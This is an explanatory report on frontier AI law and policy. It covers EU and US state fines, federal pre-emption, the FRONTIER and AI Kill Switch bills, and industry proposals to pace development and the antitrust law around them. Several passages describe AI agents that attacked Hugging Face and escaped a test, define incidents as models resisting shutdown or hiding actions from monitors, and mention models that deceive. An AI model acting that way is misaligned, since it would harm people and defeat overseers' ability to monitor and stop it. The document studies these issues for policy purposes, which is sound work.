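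An order to stop selling a model could cost a developer much more than a state fine. If the company in the example lost half its revenue for 18 days, the length of the US restrictions on Fable 5, it would lose about $490 million, close to the largest fine the EU could impose on it. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, so an attorney general who wanted a court to halt a dangerous practice might have to rely on consumer protection law. The four non-profits that sued over harm from AI agents similarly asked for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law.

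Small developers can be fined a larger share of their turnover, because the EU's alternative cap of €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, although the fine must be proportionate.

Political pressure may keep European fines well below the maximum. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A group of researchers and civil society organisations had urged the Commission not to hold back. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

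Early action by regulators can change companies' behaviour before any fine. Christoph gives the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, and later against other platforms. It fined none of them in the first year, but Christoph writes that companies took compliance more seriously once they saw officials asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

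### What regulators can handle

The AI Office is adding 38 people, AP reports. If two people spent two weeks reading each of the 30 or so copyright replies, the work would take about 120 person-weeks, or just over three weeks for all the new staff. That reading time is a guess, but the estimate suggests that the office can manage the requests it has sent so far. The safety replies are fewer but harder to read, and the new staff will also have to enforce other parts of the AI Act.

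Evaluating a model would strain the office much more. It would need secure computers, a team able to find weaknesses the developer missed, and experts without close ties to any provider, who are scarce. The Commission can appoint members of its 60-person scientific panel directly, which saves time, but they would still need equipment and staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

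Pour Demain and other groups later urged the Commission, in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, to follow up its requests with all its powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about computing use and test results. The second demand seems more urgent, because the AI Office cannot fine a company for a false answer unless it can find out that the answer is false.

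New York's DIGIT has a smaller job, at least at first. If the RAISE Act covers five to eight large developers, the office will receive 20 to 32 quarterly summaries a year, plus frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, which a small team can read. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the law. That is not enough for DIGIT to also test every new model itself, so it will probably depend on the Binghamton centre and on employees who report inaccurate filings.

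## Complying when state, federal and foreign rules overlap

A developer covered by several laws can meet the strictest version of each rule everywhere or write a separate procedure for each jurisdiction. California's and New York's laws are similar enough for one set of documents to cover most duties in both states. The developer still needs to handle incident reports, EU files and audits separately. In 2027, Congress may override some state duties or add federal ones.

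### One procedure or several

| Task | Can one version serve several regimes? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes for California and New York, if it meets New York's call for detail. EU Code signatories must add more, including harmful manipulation |
| Transparency report | Yes for California and New York |
| Internal-use summary | Yes, but the company sends it to each state separately |
| Incident report | One investigation can serve all regimes, but definitions, deadlines and forms differ |
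| EU Model Report | No, because it contains details that would be dangerous to publish |
| Audit | Mostly no. Illinois wants a check of compliance with its own law, while outside evaluators under the EU Code test the model |

Companies can rarely avoid a state's rules by changing the product for that state, because they train one model for the whole country. Blocking New York users would not necessarily exempt a company from New York's rules if staff in the state help develop the model.

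For incidents, it works best for the company to apply the shortest deadline to its own investigation but report only to the offices whose definitions the event meets. For example, a single death linked to a chatbot's advice might be reportable to the AI Office but not to Cal OES. If the company reported it to Cal OES anyway, staff there would have to review an event their law doesn't cover, and the confidentiality rule for incident reports might not protect the report.

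A developer should consider the legal risk before publishing its strictest rule as a promise. SB 53 allows 15 days to report most incidents. If a company promises in its framework to report within 72 hours but takes four days, it has met the statutory deadline but broken its own framework, which is also a violation. It can avoid this risk by setting the 72-hour deadline in an internal procedure instead, but outsiders then lose the benefit of a public commitment.

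### Using a federal standard to satisfy state law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard instead. Cal OES can designate the standard for California, and DIGIT can do so for New York. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, sets out New York's procedure:

1. DIGIT adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
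2. The developer declares to DIGIT that it intends to follow that standard.
3. New York then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The developer sends DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities.
4. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or DIGIT revokes the regulation, which it must do if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

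Neither state appears to have designated a standard as of early December 2026. Few options exist, because no federal statute in force requires frontier developers to report these incidents. A guidance document can also qualify, however, so a state may not have to wait for Congress to pass a law.

A developer that opts into a federal standard and then breaks it also violates New York's RAISE Act. Suppose DIGIT designated a federal rule with a 48-hour deadline, and a developer that had opted in reported after 60 hours. It would have met New York's own 72-hour limit but still violated the act, and it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Even voluntary federal guidance would become binding on a company that opted in. A developer should therefore compare the federal and state deadlines and definitions before opting in. The arrangement covers only incident reporting,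 so the company would still need its framework and transparency reports.

### Who can displace state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can expressly pre-empt state law by naming in a statute the subjects on which states may no longer act. If a statute does not mention pre-emption, a court can still find that a particular state rule conflicts with federal law.

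A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but the executive can ask a court to strike the law down, or withhold federal money where Congress has allowed it to attach conditions. President Trump has tried both. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding in a federal broadband programme.

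In the best-known lawsuits, xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled. In July, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly pre-empt conflicting laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

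Political pressure has also helped stop a state bill without a court case. In February, the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

Neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. On 5 November, the department announced a new Super Intelligence Task Force that will absorb its "prior AI Task Force", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The new task force's listed duties concern criminal and civil enforcement against unlawful uses of AI and do not mention state laws. Challenging state laws may therefore have become a lower priority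 for the department, though it could still sue. For now, a developer that stopped filing because of the executive order or the FTC's proposal would have no new law to rely on in court.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed on 23 July. It has no three-year limit, so its restrictions on the states would be permanent unless Congress changed them.

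The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but change the test of company size. A developer would count as large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. An independent start-up with $80 million in sales and $2 billion in training costs is exempt from the heavier state duties but would have the corresponding federal ones.

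Much of the work would be familiar to a company that already complies with state law. It would publish a framework and transparency reports, send quarterly summaries of internal use and undergo an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's. Some duties would be stricter:

- A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to choose an easy standard.
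- Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify as a loss of control.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, a point that SB 53 leaves unsettled, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the government within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

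The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days. Renewals would require new findings. The developer could get a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The bill would also forbid federal officials from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

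The last rule responds to cases like the suspension of Fable 5. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that Congress should act soon because officials now rely on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process. The bill would help less than it first appears to, because courts could not normally review a provisional order and a hearing could take 30 days to produce a decision. Fable 5 was back on sale sooner than that. Officials could also claim that a future export order rested on a lesser danger, which the bill does not cover.

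### The clause on state laws

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate companies that use AI but don't develop it. SB 53's whistleblower protections seem to fall outside these areas, so they might stay in force.

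It is unclear what "new" means. California could argue that its duties are not new because they have applied since January 2026. A summary from Trahan's office undermines that reading by naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. But courts do not have to follow a sponsor's summary, so the ambiguity could lead to a long lawsuit.

Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but developers would have a year after that to publish a federal framework, so state framework duties could lapse up to a year before the federal duty replaced them. Congress could prevent this by letting each state duty continue until its federal equivalent begins.

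Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum amount of computing. So if a dangerous model were trained by distillation with less than 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act would not require a safety framework for it, and a state could not require one either.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a new outline that would turn the clause into a federal floor, leaving stricter state laws in force and overriding weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released any bill text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

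A federal law that sets a minimum standard needs a rule for deciding whether it or a state law is stricter. The FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly than New York's law does, but its ban on misleading statements is narrower, because it covers only statements that a developer knowingly makes in transparency reports. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, a developer would follow the federal definition of an incident and New York's rule on statements. If they compared whole statutes, one law might displace the other entirely. Comparing clause by clause protects the public better but saves companies very little work.

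### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The narrower AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

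The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if the computing used to develop its system cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A training run on 25,000 chips for 90 days, which can fall just short of 10^26 operations, takes 54 million chip-hours. It would meet the cost test if each chip rented for more than about $1.85 an hour. The revenue test is narrower than California's because income from other products does not count.

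| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main new work | Minimum framework standards, annual audits, federal registration, and a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Build and maintain ways to restrict or stop a system |
| Incident report | 72 hours after a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 15 days after becoming aware |
| When the government can issue an order | Before any harm, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | After a covered incident has occurred |
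| Maximum daily penalty | $1 million, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | $2 million, or $20 million for breaking an order |
| Effect on state law | Blocks three kinds of state duty; the November outline would let stricter ones survive | Displaces only state rules on disclosing public records |

A covered incident includes a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal nobody intended. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. After an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, from slowing the model to switching it off. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

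The bill might not cover the incident that preceded it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test. The department could argue that a test ends when the model escapes, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. It would be simpler to amend the exclusion so that it stops applying once a model reaches someone else's systems.

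Even a fine of $20 million a day might not be enough to make a large company obey. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day. If a shutdown cost it half of that, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying. The department could ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be a stronger threat than the fine. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is lower, but anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison.

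### The case for one national rule

Companies want one set of rules because each additional law brings new definitions, forms and deadlines. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI.

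These figures only weakly support pre-empting frontier laws in particular. The savings depend on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of the 131 laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, also says inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. But small companies are exempt from the heaviest frontier duties, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. The argument would be stronger if ten more states passed frontier laws with their own definitions.

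A better reason for a national rule is that a dangerous model threatens people in every state. Another is that no state can match the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

### The case for state authority

States have written all the binding American laws on frontier AI. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in the discussion draft. Fiefia still criticised the freeze in December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reports that nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress in September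 to regulate AI immediately without displacing state law.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". His group responded to the July bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Carson's objection has force even though the July bill is stricter than state law in several ways. If Congress bars the states from acting and federal officials then write weak rules or do not enforce them, nobody else can fill the gap. The bill would let state attorneys general sue under the federal law, but only to enforce what federal officials had required.

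A federal floor seems safer at first, while nobody knows how well the new federal office will work. Its cost to companies would depend on how strict the federal law was. If few states wanted to go further, developers would have nearly a single national rule without Congress having to forbid stricter state rules.

### What the new Congress can do

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no action since. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when bills that have not passed expire.

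The next Congress will be more open to federal standards that states can exceed. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, says he would reject a bill that bars states from going beyond federal standards, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also won a House seat. He wants federal safety requirements, independent verification and fines, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

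Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives. A federal minimum standard that preserves California's law may be hard to reconcile with the "minimally burdensome national standard" that his administration requested in March. At a December panel, Butler and Fiefia both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would be in place within a year. A narrow law on shutdown powers or incident reports might be more likely to pass than a bill that has to settle whether federal law overrides state law.

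Developers may face another state frontier AI law before Congress votes on a federal one. Fiefia, a Republican who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his frontier AI bill, and Democrats have gained full control of six more state governments.

### Planning for rules that may change

A compliance team should follow the laws in force and prepare for legal changes that would affect its work. It can keep one register that lists each duty's legal source, start date and responsible person, and the event that would end or change the duty.

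| Event | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| A court suspends a state law | Check whom the order protects, pause only the duties it covers and keep collecting the evidence |
| A state designates a federal reporting standard | Compare deadlines and definitions before opting in |
| Congress passes a ceiling | Stop state filings only when the new law displaces them, and check whether federal duties start later |
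| Congress passes a floor | Compare the laws clause by clause and follow the stricter rule until courts settle the method |

Some preparation is useful whichever rules take effect. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours is ready for the reporting rules in New York and the FRONTIER Act. Records good enough for an Illinois auditor would also support a federal audit. The ability to restrict a model by customer or shut it down would help a company comply with the Kill Switch Act or a Commerce Department order, or respond to an ordinary accident. Hiring a federal verifier now would be premature because the licensing rules do not exist.

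Contracts should also allow for changes in the law. An agreement with an auditor could let the company switch from the Illinois standard to a federal one without starting again, or cancel if Congress removes the audit requirement. The company should keep its old state records even after pre-emption. Section 9 would stop states from enforcing the displaced duties, but a court might still have to decide whether that protects a company from a case that had already begun.

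Congress cannot displace foreign law, so a developer that sells in Europe will still have to provide documentation to the AI Office, whatever happens to the state laws. If it has signed the EU Code, it will also have to provide Model Reports and incident reports. These EU documents are therefore a sensible base for the company's records.

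## Working with governments and competitors to reduce risk

Frontier developers also cooperate with each other and with governments in ways that no law requires. They share warnings about attacks, test each other's models and help officials write rules. Voluntary cooperation is still needed where reporting is mandatory, because California's confidential incident reports may never reach other developers. The most ambitious proposal is for the leading developers to slow down together, but an agreement to do so could break US antitrust law.

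### Sharing warnings and test results

AI developers work together to reduce risk mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse or tamper with them, and capabilities that could threaten public safety. Members share this information privately, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings they have sent or whether any stopped an attack.

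Developers have also tested models together, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint evaluation in 2025. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the evaluation covered only publicly released models, and suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased ones for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Leaving them out would be a loss, because a warning is most useful before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express).

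Governments receive warnings too, mainly through the testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. But a developer that expects a response like the suspension of Fable 5 after Amazon's finding has a reason not to report a weakness. Anthropic's planned scale for scoring jailbreaks could help, but only if officials agree in advance how they will respond to each score.

### Writing rules together

Developers also help to write the rules they will follow. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU Code and took comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups. The European Commission published successive drafts, so outsiders could see which commitments became weaker or stronger. Developers also commented on the White House's testing framework, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which of the developers' suggestions officials accepted.

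### The proposal to slow development

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. An earlier open letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, used the same phrase. Amodei discussed the letter in a post on X that the newsletter The Code has archived.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he reached that timeframe.

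He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He thought the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

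His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that each side complies.

A company can take the first step alone. The second could involve checkpoints, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified alignment tests before training or releasing it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

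### How companies and governments replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also posted in support, Mondaq reports. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan in his reply. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

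Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month Trump signed the White House Accord, which includes outside evaluators. His administration was therefore willing to support something like Amodei's first step, but it opposed the second step's limits on progress.

The European Commission was more welcoming. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in her annual address that she would invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development. She also planned to work with partners such as Canada and the UK on evaluating models, Mondaq reports.

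### The renewed calls of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the September plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Pacing would allow a regulator to block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

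OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the model. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI considers perplexity, combined with other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds.

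Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that came next. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Perplexity usually falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power, so a company could estimate before training when a model would reach a threshold. Scores on tests of a specific skill, such as hacking, are much harder to predict.

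Companies would first have to agree how to calculate perplexity, because two models that predict a passage equally well can have different perplexities if they divide it into different numbers of tokens. For example, if both assign the passage an overall probability of 2^−60, a model that divides it into 20 tokens has a perplexity of 2^3, or 8, while one that divides it into 30 has a perplexity of 2^2, or 4. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, provided all the companies used the same text and kept it out of their training data.

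More seriously, reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions. A threshold based on perplexity alone would miss this, much as a limit on training compute misses gains from distillation. Perplexity therefore has to be combined with other evaluations, as OpenAI suggests.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work without a joint agreement. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, press reports from September and the statements of 30 November.

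| Company and date of announcement | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside hacking evaluations, and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, for the environments |
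| OpenAI, late September | Other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve future ones | 14 days after training |

According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. La Nación reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

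These pauses are short relative to the recent pace of progress. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. If that rate continued, the length would grow by about 8% in 14 days, 27% in six weeks, and 41% to 67% in the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In a year it would grow eightfold. Anthropic's six weeks could be enough to repair known weaknesses, but it is much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

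Neither company stopped releasing models altogether. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported, and OpenAI released smaller Astra models two days after the incident that led to its September pause. These releases are consistent with Amodei's proposal, which never included a halt to releases, but saying only that both companies "paused" could easily mislead readers.

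Both companies cited their pauses when they called for stricter rules, according to Grande (2026), so it matters whether outsiders can verify the pauses. The public evidence comes mainly from the companies. Customers can see that a product launch is late, but not whether a training run has stopped. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI wrote that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

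Embedded evaluators could check a pause by comparing the list of jobs on the company's chips with records of electricity use. To confirm that a delay was deliberate, they would also need a schedule written before the decision, since a training run that moves from November to January may just be late. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because of the cost and the need to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who could see only part of the computing system could not rule out a training run elsewhere.

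### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A company can slow its own work without any antitrust problem because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only to agreements. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Felstead gives the example of a 2023 open letter calling for every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

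An agreement would address this problem but create a legal one. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. If competitors agreed to delay their models, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output.

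Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was fixed. The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. It would be low if each company decided for itself whether to pause, and highest if the companies signed a formal contract with each other. In a middle version, each company would contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a contract between the companies, but one company's failed test would still restrict its competitors' output. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but Felstead notes that they would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

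Safety might not work as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competition on price would endanger the public. It reasoned that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition gives better results. AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm many people who never bought their products. A court might accept this, but if it didn't, and customers proved that an illegal pause had cost them $100 million, the companies could owe $300 million.

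Companies can exchange other kinds of safety information with much less risk.

| Exchange between competitors | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details of a cyberattack or flaw | Low | A 2015 law on cybersecurity information exempts this kind of sharing |
| Test methods and alignment research | Fairly low | Each company still decides what to build and when to release it |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | Uncertain | The results could reveal a competitor's plans |
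| Launch dates, prices or planned capabilities | High | Companies could use them to avoid competing |
| A binding promise to delay training or release | Highest | A court may treat it as a limit on output |

A company should therefore keep sales and product staff out of safety exchanges, have a lawyer approve the agenda, and record that each participant will make its own release decisions. Holland & Knight suggests that courts would view joint safety research much more favorably if each company set its own timeline than they would a collective promise to slow down. The 2015 exemption is temporary, so lawyers need to check that it is in force before relying on it.

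### What a waiver would do

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had already asked for guidance on which forms of safety coordination antitrust law permits, in a request quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

A promise by federal officials not to sue would give only partial protection, because state attorneys general and private customers could still sue. A business review, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan, has the same weakness. Congress could give stronger protection. It has already passed a law that makes courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and lets companies limit damages to the actual loss, but the law excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception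 for limits tied to specific safety risks, which would be temporary, transparent and open to review.

A law that required every frontier developer to stop at the same threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. An American antitrust waiver would not protect companies in Europe, where the EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly includes limits on technical development.

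In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked for clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

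Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Amodei sees competition between model developers as part of the danger, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), Ferguson had called it "pretty ferocious" and a healthy sign a month earlier.

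Critics of the waiver also argued that existing law lets companies cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. Lehane thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety. He may well be right about talks, but an agreement on how fast each company develops its models is much riskier legally. A waiver that covers only "conversations" might therefore be unnecessary for most safety work and too narrow for a joint slowdown.

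### Are the developers writing rules for their own benefit?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. The leading AI developers can do this because they comment on official tests, propose thresholds and ask for rules that would bind their rivals. They also have a motive. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

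Critics also worry about the cost of regulation and the independence of evaluators. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also alleges that METR gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, though it notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. If the Accenture figure is right, the payment creates the same conflict of interest as letting companies choose their auditors.

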